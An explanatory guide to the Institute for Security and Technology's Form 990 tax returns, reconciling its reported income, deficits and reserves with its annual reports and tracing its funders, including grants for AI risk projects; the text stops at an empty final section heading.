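# The Institute for Security and Technology's finances in its Form 990 filings

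## The institute, its tax returns and where to find them

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in Oakland, California, that works on security problems created by new technology. It runs the Ransomware Task Force, a coalition against criminals who lock up an organisation's data and demand payment for its release. Its CATALINK project is a design for a communications system that national leaders could use in a nuclear crisis, and its UnDisruptable27 project helps hospitals and water utilities withstand cyberattacks. IST also studies AI, including its use in nuclear command and control. IST and outside contributors wrote a report on the risks of wider access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. On 10 September, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced two new centers, which now house its cybersecurity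 and nuclear work. AI remains a separate portfolio.

IST is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity that pays no federal income tax on its charitable work and whose donors can deduct their gifts. Its tax number is 47-5677755, and its exemption took effect on 25 February 2016. It was called Technology for Global Security until 30 July 2020, when it announced its present name in *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020). The legal entity stayed the same, and Cause IQ's *Institute for Security and Technology*, a page in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists the old name as an alias under the same tax number. Sources differ on when IST was founded: its returns give 2015, the 2020 announcement implies 2016, and the 2026 press release gives 2017. The difference matters little for the finances, since the first available return covers 2016. Funders' records from before mid-2020 may use the old name,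 but searching by tax number avoids this problem in databases that allow it.

### Getting the returns

Most US charities report their finances each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, and these filings are public. The easiest place to start is Nonprofit Explorer, a free database from the news organisation ProPublica. Searching it for the institute's tax number leads to *Institute For Security And Technology*, a page with a section for each year from 2016 to 2024.

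A charity's size determines which form it files. According to ProPublica, a charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets files the shorter Form 990-EZ. One with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard, Form 990-N, which Nonprofit Explorer does not include. IST filed Form 990-EZ for 2016 and 2017, when its revenue was $55,050 and $188,267, so less detail is available for those years. It has filed the full form since 2018.

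Each yearly block has a summary headed "Extracted Financial Data", with links below it to the return itself, as a PDF or in digital form. Confusing the two is probably the most common mistake. ProPublica warns that the summary is only a subset of the return, and for IST the omissions are large. The 2024 summary lists $3,270,371 of contributions on a single line. The full data, which the website Siviq copies from the IRS file, splits that into $691,011 of government grants and $2,579,360 from everyone else. The summary gives net assets (what IST owned minus what it owed) of $4,407,372 but doesn't show that donors had restricted $1,175,569 of it to particular purposes or periods. It also has no line for the $716,580 that IST passed on to other organisations. Someone working from the summary alone could easily, and wrongly, conclude that IST had $4.4 million free to spend and that it had spent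 another $4.4 million entirely on its own work.

A smaller hazard is that ProPublica's page may not reflect amended returns. A duplicate download link can be a sign that one exists, and the first page of the full return has a box indicating whether it is amended. Ceres' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), from an unrelated charity, shows how ProPublica displays a full return, with the submission date at the top and that box just below.

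### Which part answers which question

The full form runs to twelve parts plus schedules, and most readers need only a few of them.

| Part | Question it answers | What to watch for with IST |
|---|---|---|
| Part III | What did the programs do, and what did they cost? | IST gave a cost for each program in 2022, but one combined figure in 2023 and 2024 |
| Part VII | Who runs the organisation, and what does it pay them? | Also covers contractors who received more than $100,000 |
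| Part IX | What did the money buy? | Divides each cost among programs, administration and fundraising (functional expenses); the charity itself decides how to divide salaries |
| Part X | What does it own and owe? | Separates donor-restricted funds from the rest |
| Part XI | Why did net assets change? | Includes items outside the year's income and spending |
| Schedule A | Is its support broad enough for a public charity? | IST changed the test it used in 2023 |
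| Schedule B | Who gave large sums? | Public copies omit the names |
| Schedule D | How does the return differ from the audited accounts? | Donated services explain most of the gap |
| Schedule I | Which organisations received grants from it? | Includes money for projects under fiscal sponsorship, where IST receives and pays out funds for a project without its own tax exemption |
| Schedule J | How does top pay divide into salary, bonus and benefits? | Covers only the best-paid people |
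| Schedule O | What explanations did the charity add? | Some are a single sentence |

Part XI is needed to reconcile the balance sheet in years when the change in IST's net assets differs from its revenue minus expenses. In 2022 IST took in $1,740,501 more than it spent, yet its net assets rose by $1,928,001. The other $187,500 is a prior-period adjustment, a correction to an earlier year, which Siviq's *Institute for Security and Technology* page for 2022 lists among the raw fields. In 2024 the difference is only $13,869, due to a fall in the value of investments.

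On Schedule A, IST reported public support of 43.4% for 2022 and 99.5% for 2023. The percentage jumped because IST switched to a legal test under which it no longer subtracted any money from large donors. For 2022 it had subtracted $4,177,579 before calculating the percentage. An influx of new small donors alone could not explain the jump, because each percentage covers five years of giving and the two periods share four of those years.

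IST's public Form 990 filings don't identify its funders. A charity must report its large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but public charities such as IST, unlike private foundations, may keep the names from the public. In the public data for 2022 and 2023, Schedule B contains a single placeholder entry, with the word "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name, address and amount, so even the number of donors is missing.

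### When a grant counts as income

Much of what follows about IST's good and bad years depends on one accounting rule. On its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 IST ticked the box for accrual accounting, under which an organisation records income when it gains a right to the money, whether or not the cash has arrived. With a grant, that right normally begins with the funder's promise. If the promise is unconditional, the charity counts the whole grant as income in the year of the promise, including money that the funder will pay, and the charity will spend, in later years. (Strictly, it discounts distant payments a little.)

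In an invented example, a foundation promises a charity $600,000 in December of year 1 for a two-year project, with half to arrive in each of the next two Januaries. The charity spends $300,000 in each of years 2 and 3, and has no other money coming in or going out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Spending | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Surplus or deficit | +$600,000 | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
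| Donor-restricted funds at year end | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Still due from the funder at year end | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

This charity did its work on schedule and on budget, but its returns show a large surplus followed by two years of losses. Someone who read only the first return would think the charity was rich, and someone who read only the second might think it was in trouble. It is safer to read several years together and check the donor-restricted net assets in Part X before drawing conclusions from a deficit.

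IST's balance sheets reflect the rule. At the end of 2023, others owed IST $1,063,000, according to Siviq's *Institute for Security and Technology* page for that year. IST listed this under accounts receivable, which usually means unpaid bills, but its fee income that year was only $34,990, so nearly all of the $1,063,000 was almost certainly promised grants and gifts that IST had already counted as income. A year later, IST listed $500,672 on the line for pledges and grants.

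If a funder can keep or reclaim a grant unless the charity meets a measurable requirement, the charity counts the money as income only as it meets that requirement. It might have to raise matching funds, for example, or incur costs that the funder then reimburses. Many government grants work this way. A restriction on use doesn't delay the income, so money given "for ransomware work only" counts at once, even though the charity cannot spend it on anything else.

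### Other records, and what each can prove

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) posts its annual reports for 2022 to 2025 on its donation page. They come out well before its tax returns, so some of their figures are preliminary and later differ from the return. The *Annual Report 2023* (2024), for example, appeared in March 2024, eight months before IST's chief executive signed the return for the same year. An annual report is therefore good evidence of what IST told its supporters at the time, but weaker evidence of the final totals. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is for now the main source on IST's 2025 finances.

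Audited accounts carry more weight because an independent accountant has checked them. IST reported on its returns that it has such audits, and its donation page introduces links to financial statements for each year. Schedule D of the return also gives the audited totals and reconciles them with the return's figures. For 2023, audited expenses were $2,669,219, against $2,449,158 on the return. The $220,061 difference is entirely donated (in-kind) services, which the audited accounts count as both income and expense and Form 990 leaves out. In 2022 the two totals were only $31,682 apart because two larger differences partly offset each other: $281,682 of donated services appears only in the audited accounts, and $250,000 of fiscal sponsorship money appears only on the return.

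Some of the donor information withheld from Schedule B is available in funders' own records. A private foundation must list each grant it paid, with recipient and amount, on its Form 990-PF, and many foundations also publish their own grant databases. The Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* page, for instance, lists a 12-month award of $70,000, dated 4 November 2022, for building up IST's fundraising. The page is solid evidence of the award, its purpose and its date, but not of the year in which IST recorded the income. If the grant was unconditional, IST should have counted all of it in 2022, although most of the term fell in 2023, while the foundation's own return would list it in whichever year the foundation paid it. Nobody can reconstruct IST's total income from such records, because companies, individuals and government agencies don't file Form 990-PF.

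Then there are the aggregators, websites that repackage IRS data. They are handy for finding a document and unreliable as a substitute for it:

- An AI-written summary on Impala's *INSTITUTE FOR SECURITY AND TECHNOLOGY* page puts IST's operating budget for 2024 at $3.7 million. IST reported expenses of $4,436,894. Subtracting the $716,580 in grants to other organisations leaves $3,720,314, so that is probably where the figure comes from, but a reader who took it for total spending would be 16% too low.
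- Cause IQ tags IST as "partially liquidated", although IST answered no to that question on its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. It also sets the chief executive's pay for 2022 beside the revenue for 2023.
- Siviq has "No" for audited financial statements in its 2023 checklist, while the raw data further down the same page has IST's answer as yes. In its 2024 spending table, Siviq drops two of the three items under other expenses, so the lines add up to $14,448 less than the total.

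Siviq remains useful because it reproduces the IRS fields underneath its own tables. Where the two differ, the fields are the better source, and a PDF of the return is better than either.

### The return for 2025

IST's financial year ends on 31 December, so its return is due by 15 May. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends the deadline by six months, and IST seems to do this routinely. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received each of its returns for 2019 to 2023 between 2 and 15 November of the following year. The extended deadline for the 2025 return was Monday 16 November 2026, because the 15th was a Sunday.

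On 5 June 2026, the newest return on ProPublica's page for IST was the one for 2024, which fits that pattern. No 2025 return seems to have been public by early December, though IST may well have filed one. The IRS received the 2022 return on 15 November 2023, and Cause IQ posted it on 22 January 2024. A similar delay would put the 2025 return online around January 2027. Anyone who needs it sooner can ask IST for a copy, which federal law requires a charity to provide once it has filed.

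## Income, spending and reserves from 2016 to 2025

IST's revenue rose from $55,050 in 2016 to $4,788,129 in 2023, then fell by a quarter in 2024. The table gives the totals from its returns, which ProPublica lists by year.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $55,050 | $84,286 | −$29,236 | $23,553 |
| 2017 | $188,267 | $126,362 | +$61,905 | $85,457 |
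| 2018 | $386,886 | $245,751 | +$141,135 | $226,592 |
| 2019 | $484,328 | $411,304 | +$73,024 | $347,183 |
| 2020 | $691,948 | $538,617 | +$153,331 | $500,514 |
| 2021 | $1,457,910 | $969,109 | +$488,801 | $989,315 |
| 2022 | $4,408,210 | $2,667,709 | +$1,740,501 | $2,917,316 |
| 2023 | $4,788,129 | $2,449,158 | +$2,338,971 | $5,270,157 |
| 2024 | $3,587,978 | $4,436,894 | −$848,916 | $4,407,372 |

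Revenue doubled in 2021 and tripled in 2022, the year after IST's Ransomware Task Force published its main report. Spending grew more slowly, so IST ran a surplus every year from 2017 to 2023. Expenses dipped in 2023 only because the 2022 total includes $658,488 that IST passed on under fiscal sponsorship. Without that money, they would have risen by 22%. Expenses rose by 81% in 2024, or by 52% excluding the $716,580 that IST gave to other organisations that year.

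IST ended 2016 with $23,553 despite a deficit of $29,236, so it must have started the year with about $53,000, unless it also corrected its balance sheet. This is a small clue that IST was founded in 2015, as its returns state, rather than on the later dates given elsewhere.

Nearly all of IST's revenue comes from gifts and grants, which made up between 91% and 100% of the total in every year from 2017 on. In 2016 they came to more than 100% because a $10,000 loss on fundraising events reduced total revenue. The share was lowest in 2024, when IST also had $140,209 in fees for services and $167,667 from investments. Because IST has so little other income, the date of a single large grant can determine whether it reports a good year or a bad one.

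### The 2024 deficit

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran a deficit of $848,916 in 2024, in contrast to seven years of surpluses. A footnote in its *2024 Annual Report* explains much of the deficit: IST received $1 million for its 2024 programs in late December 2023, and accounting rules put that income in 2023.

Moving the gift to the year it was meant for changes both years:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
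|---|---|---|
| Revenue on the return | $4,788,129 | $3,587,978 |
| Revenue with the gift moved | $3,788,129 | $4,587,978 |
| Surplus or deficit on the return | +$2,338,971 | −$848,916 |
| Surplus with the gift moved | +$1,338,971 | +$151,084 |

With the gift moved from 2023 to 2024, revenue rises by 21% in 2024 instead of falling by 25%. The gift has to be subtracted from 2023 because adding it to 2024 alone would count it twice. The adjusted figures are only a test. IST still reported a deficit for 2024, and anyone quoting the adjusted figure of $151,084 should explain how it was calculated.

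The test is somewhat biased in IST's favor because it moves only one gift. Some of the income that IST recorded in 2024 was presumably for work in 2025 or later, and a consistent test would move that income out of 2024 too. The public records don't give the dates needed to do this for every grant.

The balance sheet offers a better check because it covers all the grants at once. According to Siviq, IST's donor-restricted funds fell by $1,040,615 during 2024, from $2,216,184 to the $1,175,569 mentioned earlier. Its unrestricted funds grew by $177,830 over the same period, from $3,053,973 to $3,231,803, so the entire fall in net assets was in restricted money. If IST treated the December gift as restricted to 2024, that gift alone would account for nearly all of the drop in restricted funds.

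Both checks suggest that IST was mostly spending money it had raised in advance. They don't show that it could sustain the higher spending, which depended on what it raised next.

### Matching the annual reports to the returns

IST's annual reports and Form 990 returns give different totals for the same year. The differences for 2024 are easy to reconcile.

| 2024 | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
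| Annual report | $3,702,639 | $4,565,424 |
| Take out in-kind services | −$128,530 | −$128,530 |
| Add back the unrealised investment loss | +$13,869 | – |
| Form 990 | $3,587,978 | $4,436,894 |

Reconciling the annual report with Form 990 involves removing in-kind services from both income and spending, which doesn't change the surplus or deficit. The annual report subtracts the unrealised loss on investments that IST still held from investment income, while Form 990 lists it separately in Part XI, so the loss has to be added back to the annual report's figure. Subtracting it again would leave a gap of $27,738.

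The annual report's expenses exceed its revenue by $862,785, and net assets on the return fell by the same amount. Because the two figures match, the annual report probably captured everything that changed IST's net assets that year.

#### 2023: a preliminary total that was much too low

The Institute for Security and Technology labelled the tables in its 2023 annual report as operational data and referred readers to audited accounts that were still to come. The warning was necessary. The report put revenue at $3,899,742, nearly $900,000 less than the return, and taking out in-kind services makes the gap wider still. Comparing the individual lines closes it:

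| 2023 revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual report | $3,899,742 |
| Take out in-kind services | −$220,062 |
| Add gifts and grants missing from the annual report | +$1,063,000 |
| Add missing investment and other income | +$45,449 |
| Form 990 | $4,788,129 |

The $1,063,000 is exactly the amount that others still owed IST at the end of 2023, so the annual report seems to have left out money that funders had promised but not yet paid.

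The $1 million December gift was very probably part of that sum. If so, neither annual report includes it: the 2023 report left it out because the cash had not arrived, and the 2024 report because it counted as 2023 income.

The total expenses in the 2023 annual report match the audited figure to the dollar. A preliminary report can therefore be reliable on spending but far off on income, probably because a charity knows what it has paid before its accountants have settled which pledges count as income.

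#### 2022: an unexplained $187,500

The Institute for Security and Technology reported three different revenue totals for 2022: $4,595,710 in its *Annual Report 2022*, $4,439,892 in its audited accounts and $4,408,210 in its Form 990 return. Donated services and fiscal sponsorship money explain the difference between the audited accounts and the return. They don't explain the $187,500 difference between the annual report and the return, which equals the prior-period adjustment in Part XI of the return.

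Government grants, fees and other income match, so the whole difference is in gifts and grants from private sources. The most likely explanation is that IST first counted some private money as 2022 income, and its accountants later decided that it belonged to 2021 or earlier. They would then have added it directly to net assets rather than counting it in 2022 revenue. If so, the table at the start of this section understates revenue in one of the earlier years.

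This is an inference, and Schedule O probably won't confirm or refute it, because the return data on Siviq show that IST ticked the box for Schedule O notes on Parts VI and IX but not on Part XI. The notes to the 2022 audited accounts are more likely to do so, since accounting rules require an organisation to disclose the correction of an error in earlier accounts. IST offers the audited accounts through its donation page.

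The annual report and the return differ less on expenses. The report's total of $2,653,707 is $14,002 below the return's, and nearly all of the difference is in administrative costs.

The 2022 and 2023 annual reports also use "contributed income" to mean different things. The $220,062 reported in 2023 is in-kind services, to within a dollar. The $385,593 reported in 2022 must be ordinary donations, because the annual report's private income matches the return (apart from the $187,500) only if it includes them. Reconciling the reports with the returns therefore requires removing "contributed income" in 2023 but not in 2022.

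#### The same check for other years

The balance sheet check works without an annual report, which is useful for the years before 2022. It uses one equation:

Closing net assets = opening net assets + revenue − expenses + unrealised investment gains or losses + corrections and other changes

In four of the years from 2017 to 2024, IST's net assets changed by the amount of its surplus or deficit, allowing for $1 of rounding in 2017. In 2022, the difference between the two was the $187,500 adjustment. In 2023, it was an unrealised gain of $13,870. A loss of $13,869 in 2024 almost exactly reversed that gain, perhaps because IST sold the investments and recorded the profit as revenue.

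In the remaining year, 2019, net assets rose by $47,567 more than the surplus. Part XI of the full 2019 return may explain the difference, but the ProPublica summary doesn't include that part. The amount is small by IST's present standards, but it was almost 14% of its net assets at the time.

### How large are the reserves?

IST's net assets of $4,407,372 at the end of 2024 equaled about 12 months of that year's spending. Donors had restricted 27% of that total, so IST could not freely draw on all of it if its grants ended.

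The next table separates restricted from unrestricted money. Its last column shows how many months of expenses the unrestricted money would cover at that year's rate of spending.

| End of year | Donor-restricted | Unrestricted | Months of spending covered by unrestricted funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $293,147 | $696,168 | 8.6 |
| 2022 | $1,455,425 | $1,461,891 | 6.6 |
| 2023 | $2,216,184 | $3,053,973 | 15.0 |
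| 2024 | $1,175,569 | $3,231,803 | 8.7 |

A common rule of thumb is for charities to keep three to six months of spending in reserve, and IST held more than that in all four years. Its unrestricted funds grew every year in dollar terms, so the drop from 15 months of reserves to under nine came entirely from higher spending.

The 8.7-month figure includes grants to other organisations, which IST would not have to keep making in a crisis. Without those grants, the same money would cover 10.4 months. But IST's costs kept rising, and at its 2025 rate of spending, its unrestricted funds at the end of 2024 would have lasted just under seven months.

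Unrestricted funds can include assets other than cash. IST's net assets at the end of 2024 included $500,672 in uncollected pledges and grants, and the split between restricted and unrestricted funds doesn't show how much of that money was unrestricted. The cash and investment lines in Part X are a better guide to whether IST could pay its staff the next month.

### The 2025 figures

The Institute for Security and Technology reported revenue of $9,681,574 and expenses of $5,684,776 in its 2025 annual report, leaving a surplus of $3,996,798. These figures are unaudited. Revenue was 161% higher than in the 2024 annual report, and expenses were 25% higher. Grants from non-government sources brought in $9,279,924, or 96% of revenue.

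IST described the 2025 figures as operational data, as it had the figures in its 2022 and 2023 reports. The revenue on the return was $187,500 lower than the preliminary figure in 2022 and $888,387 higher in 2023. A $1 million revision in either direction would still leave 2025 as IST's largest year by a wide margin, but it would change the surplus by a quarter. The audited accounts or the return should replace these figures once either is available.

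IST's final 2025 revenue will be higher than the 2025 table shows if the table leaves out promised money, as the 2023 table seems to have done. It will be lower if IST counted cash that arrived in 2025 from pledges already in its 2024 income. The table also includes $124,211 of "contributed income", which may mean donations or in-kind services. If it means in-kind services, the return will leave it out of both revenue and expenses.

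A good part of the new money in 2025 is likely for work in 2026 and beyond, since revenue rose by $6.0 million while spending rose by only $1.1 million. IST's annual report doesn't show how much, because it names supporters but gives no amounts or grant periods. IST's 2025 spending of $5.7 million is a better guide to its size than its revenue of roughly $10 million.

The announced total of a large grant is a poor guide to when IST will record the income. In its 2022 annual report, IST announced a $2 million commitment that ran through 2024 and another of $1 million for its ransomware work. Together these come to $3 million, but the table in the same report lists only $2,719,500 of non-government grants for the year, so IST can't have recorded both commitments in full on that line in 2022.

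The balance sheet in the 2025 return should help show how much of its reserves IST can spend freely. If the annual report's figures hold and there are no other adjustments, net assets at the end of 2025 will be about $8.4 million, and Part X of the return will show how much of that is donor-restricted. Unrestricted funds would be $3.2 million if the whole 2025 surplus is restricted and $7.2 million if none of it is, enough for about seven months or 15 months at the 2025 rate of spending. The line for pledges and grants receivable will show how much of the money had yet to arrive. Until the return is available, the best evidence is the length of each grant, where funders give it on their own pages.

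## Finding out who gave the money

IST's annual reports name most of its supporters, so they are the best place to start looking for the donors missing from its returns. The funders' own tax returns, grant databases and announcements can then supply the amounts, dates and purposes of the grants.

### Starting with the supporter lists

IST thanks its supporters in each annual report without giving amounts. The 2025 list is the easiest to use because all 27 names are in text. The lists for 2022 to 2024 consist partly of logos, which don't appear in copied text or in programs that read only text. A text copy of the 2023 report includes only a few names from the main list, among them Meta, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the German foreign ministry. It is safer to look at the pages in the PDF itself.

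Even a complete list does not name every donor, because some in 2023 and 2025 chose to remain anonymous. The 2023 list also includes in-kind supporters, so a company on it may have given services and no money.

A funder can also be on the list without having made a new grant that year. The Hewlett Foundation is on the 2025 list, although its Cyber Initiative, through which it had funded IST, closed in 2023. It may be listed because a two-year grant from April 2023 ran into 2025. Another foundation, Carnegie Corporation of New York, is missing from the 2025 list, although its page *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* lists a two-year grant of $400,000 dated 11 December 2025. If IST left that grant out of its preliminary 2025 accounts too, its final revenue for the year could be higher.

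### Looking up the amounts

Form 990-PF has no field for a recipient's tax number, so searches of private foundations' returns have to use names, including Technology for Global Security for grants before mid-2020. Searches also need the funder's legal name. Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, gives publicly as Craig Newmark Philanthropies, but the tax records are under the Craig Newmark Foundation. Community foundations and other public charities list their grants in Schedule I of Form 990, not on Form 990-PF.

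Some funders publish details of their grants. Hewlett has a web page for each grant, usually with the amount, date and term. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data, has published lists of its grants with amounts, such as the one in *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*. IST usually explains what a grant is for in its own announcements, and sometimes gives the amount. The "funding" tag on its website brings up only two of these announcements, so searching for each funder by name works better.

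Grantable, a commercial database, uses funders' tax filings to list 28 grants to IST from 13 funders between 2020 and 2024. It's a good starting point, but one listing is probably a duplicate and several grants are missing.

### Newmark, Hewlett and McGovern

Craig Newmark is IST's largest known funder. *Craig Newmark Philanthropies donated $450k to boost anti-ransomware coalition* (Riley, 2021) reported an early gift to the Ransomware Task Force. Newmark also gave the $3.2 million for UnDisruptable27, and he announced that gift at an IST event on 12 June 2025. According to IST's *$3.2 million from Craig Newmark Philanthropies accelerates IST’s UnDisruptable27 effort* (2025), the money covers two years, and Newmark had already paid for the pilot.

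In the table below, dates that include a month are award or announcement dates. A year alone is the year Grantable lists for the grant.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2017 | Hewlett | $100,000 | Attacks that flood websites with traffic | Hewlett Foundation |
| Jun 2018 | Hewlett | $200,000 | The same project | Hewlett Foundation |
| Sep 2018 | Hewlett | $50,000 | Strategic plan | Hewlett Foundation |
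| Feb 2020 | Hewlett | $400,000 | Cyber program | Hewlett Foundation |
| 2020 | Hewlett | $97,000 | General operating support | Grantable |
| Jun 2021 | Newmark | $450,000 | Ransomware Task Force | Riley |
| Nov 2021 | Hewlett | $375,000 | Ransomware Task Force | Hewlett Foundation |
| Jun 2022 | Hewlett | $1,000,000 | Cyber program | Hewlett Foundation |
| Nov 2022 | Hewlett | $70,000 | Fundraising | Hewlett Foundation |
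| 2022 | Newmark | $1,000,000 | General purpose | Grantable |
| 2022 | McGovern | $300,000 | Security of the "global commons" | Grantable |
| Apr 2023 | Hewlett | $1,000,000 | Cyber program | Hewlett Foundation |
| Sep 2023 | Hewlett | $20,000 | Website redesign | Hewlett Foundation |
| 2023 | Newmark | $2,000,000 | General purpose | Grantable |
| 2023 | McGovern | $400,000 | Risks of open-source AI | Grantable |
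| 2024 | Newmark | $700,000 | General purpose | Grantable |
| 2024 | McGovern | $400,000 | Risks of large language models | Grantable |
| Jun 2025 | Newmark | $3,200,000 | UnDisruptable27 | Institute for Security and Technology |

These grants total about $7.4 million from Newmark, $3.3 million from Hewlett and $1.1 million from McGovern. IST depended heavily on Hewlett in its early years. In 2018 Hewlett awarded it $250,000, and IST's total revenue that year was $386,886.

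News reports can get amounts slightly wrong. FedScoop's *Ransomware Task Force receives more than $800,000 in second year* gives Hewlett's contribution as $350,000, but Hewlett's database lists $375,000. The database is the better source, and its figure also fits the headline better, because adding Newmark's $450,000 makes $825,000.

That Hewlett grant probably explains the $187,500 correction in IST's 2022 accounts. Hewlett awarded the $375,000 in November 2021, and Grantable lists it as two payments of $187,500, in 2021 and 2022. If so, the second payment is the money that IST's accountants moved out of 2022, and IST's 2021 revenue was $1,645,410 rather than the $1,457,910 on its return.

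Newmark's gifts are harder to total. In 2022 IST announced that he had committed $2 million through 2024. In May 2023, *IST announces new partners, funding to advance the Future of Digital Security* (2023) announced $1 million from him for that year, half of which he had already pledged. Adding the two figures would therefore probably count $500,000 twice.

According to Grantable, Newmark's foundation gave IST $2 million in 2023, $1 million more than IST announced that May. Newmark is therefore the most likely donor of the $1 million that IST received in late December 2023, but this isn't proven because Form 990-PF doesn't give the date of each payment.

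The UnDisruptable27 grant may also explain much of IST's 2025 surplus. If the grant was unconditional, IST should have recorded nearly all of it in 2025, and it would have made up about a third of that year's revenue. If IST spent it evenly over two years, about $2.3 million would have been left at the end of December, more than half of the $4.0 million surplus. In July, the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) announced further support from Newmark for its wider work on digital security but did not give an amount.

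Hewlett may become a large funder again. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a plan to give $100 million through 2031 for work on the security of emerging technologies, including AI and the protection of hospitals and water systems. Eli Sugarman, who once directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading the plan. IST's work fits the plan's description, but the announcement doesn't name IST as a recipient.

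### The AI money

The earliest AI grant in these records is McGovern's $400,000 in 2023 for work on the risks of open-source AI. It seems to have paid for the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, which IST described in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024). IST held working sessions with people from AI labs, universities and think tanks, and Zoë Brammer wrote up the results in December 2023 as *How Does Access Impact Risk?* Brammer compared six categories of risk at seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and concluded that open access brings security and compliance risks.

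Grantable twice lists McGovern's 2024 grant for work on large language models. Form 990-PF lists grants paid separately from grants approved for later payment, so a program may have copied the same grant from both lists. Or McGovern may have made two separate payments of $400,000. The foundation's return would show which explanation is right. In March 2025, IST announced more money from McGovern in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025).

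Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported at least two AI projects at IST. Its grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $240,597 for a study of why US export controls on AI chips fail. IST introduced the study in *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving also supported the Security Level 5 Task Force, which drafted a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state hackers. IST doesn't state the amount of that support.

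The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, supported IST's survey of national security professionals (*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, 2025). The two organisations then became partners in a project on AI systems that improve themselves, with an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The partnership suggests that the Future of Life Institute gave the grant.

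| Year | Funder | AI project | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | McGovern | Risks of open-source AI | $400,000 | Grantable |
| 2023 | Google.org | Digital Futures Project | Not disclosed | Institute for Security and Technology |
| 2023 | Omidyar Network | Generative AI and social identity | $150,000 | Grantable |
| 2024 | McGovern | Risks of large language models | $400,000 | Grantable |
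| By 2025 | Open Philanthropy | AI chip export controls | $240,597 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Security Level 5 Task Force | Not disclosed | Institute for Security and Technology |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | AI Risk Barometer | Not disclosed | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Dec 2025 | Carnegie | AI training for nuclear experts | $400,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
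| 2026 | Probably Future of Life Institute | Self-improving AI | $875,000 | Institute for Security and Technology |

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, chose IST as one of nine organisations in the first round of its $20 million Digital Futures Project. Google has often given through the Tides Foundation, a charity that makes grants on behalf of other donors, and Grantable lists $300,000 from Tides to IST in 2023. That may be Google's money, but the stated purpose, "equity, human rights, and economic empowerment", doesn't mention Google or AI.

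The table leaves out $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists the money as general support in 2024, so IST could spend it on any of its work.

The McGovern and Omidyar grants for 2023 and 2024 total $950,000, or about 7% of all contributions to IST from 2020 to 2024. Including the Tides and Tallinn money would raise the share to 11%. AI's share probably grew in 2025, but most of the grant amounts are missing. IST reported $9,279,924 in non-government grants that year, of which $3.2 million came from Newmark and about $6 million from other donors.

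Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge are all on the 2025 supporter list and probably account for part of that. Some of their money may not have been for AI. Longview and Founders Pledge also belong to a group of funders with $10.2 million for reducing nuclear risks, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. A funder whose website doesn't mention IST may still have given it money. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page, for example, includes only some of its institutional grants. The funders' tax returns for 2025 should show some of the missing amounts.

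### How much of the money is traceable

Grantable's 28 grants add up to $8,866,008. IST reported contributions of $14,445,182 on its returns for 2020 to 2024, so Grantable appears to account for 61% of the money. Correcting the known errors raises the figure slightly:

| | Amount | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Grantable's total | $8,866,008 | 61% |
| Remove the second McGovern entry for 2024 | −$400,000 | |
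| Add the missing half of Hewlett's February 2020 grant | +$200,000 | |
| Add Newmark's 2021 gift | +$450,000 | |
| Add Tallinn's 2024 gift | +$400,000 | |
| Corrected total | $9,516,008 | 66% |

Hewlett awarded IST $400,000 in February 2020, but Grantable lists only one payment, of $200,000 in 2021. Hewlett probably paid the other half while IST was still called Technology for Global Security, so the change of name may explain why that payment is missing.

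The 66% is an estimate. If McGovern paid $400,000 twice in 2024, the share is 69%. The estimate could also be too low because an unconditional grant promised in 2024 and paid in 2025 is in IST's total but generally not in Grantable's. The $187,500 correction never appeared as a contribution on a return, although Hewlett's payment is in Grantable's total. Adding the correction to the contributions lowers the share from 66% to 65%.

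Donor-advised funds can also hide who gave the money. These are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, and the charity's return names the charity rather than the donor. The $145,000 from San Francisco's Jewish Community Federation may have come from such accounts. If so, anyone who found the original donor's announcement and added that amount to the total would count the same money twice. The same could happen with Google and Tides.

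Funders' own web pages cover much less of the total. Hewlett's pages and the Tallinn entry show $3,265,000 between 2020 and 2024, or 23% of contributions. Most of the difference comes from Newmark and McGovern grants that Grantable copied from tax returns, so those are the returns to check first.

A second aggregator, Granted, puts foundation grants to IST at $9 million, but this is close to Grantable's total only by coincidence and doesn't confirm it. Granted lists each of its six 2022 grants to IST twice, and without the duplicates its total is about $6.4 million. It also leaves out most of the smaller funders and Newmark's 2024 grant.

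### Governments and companies

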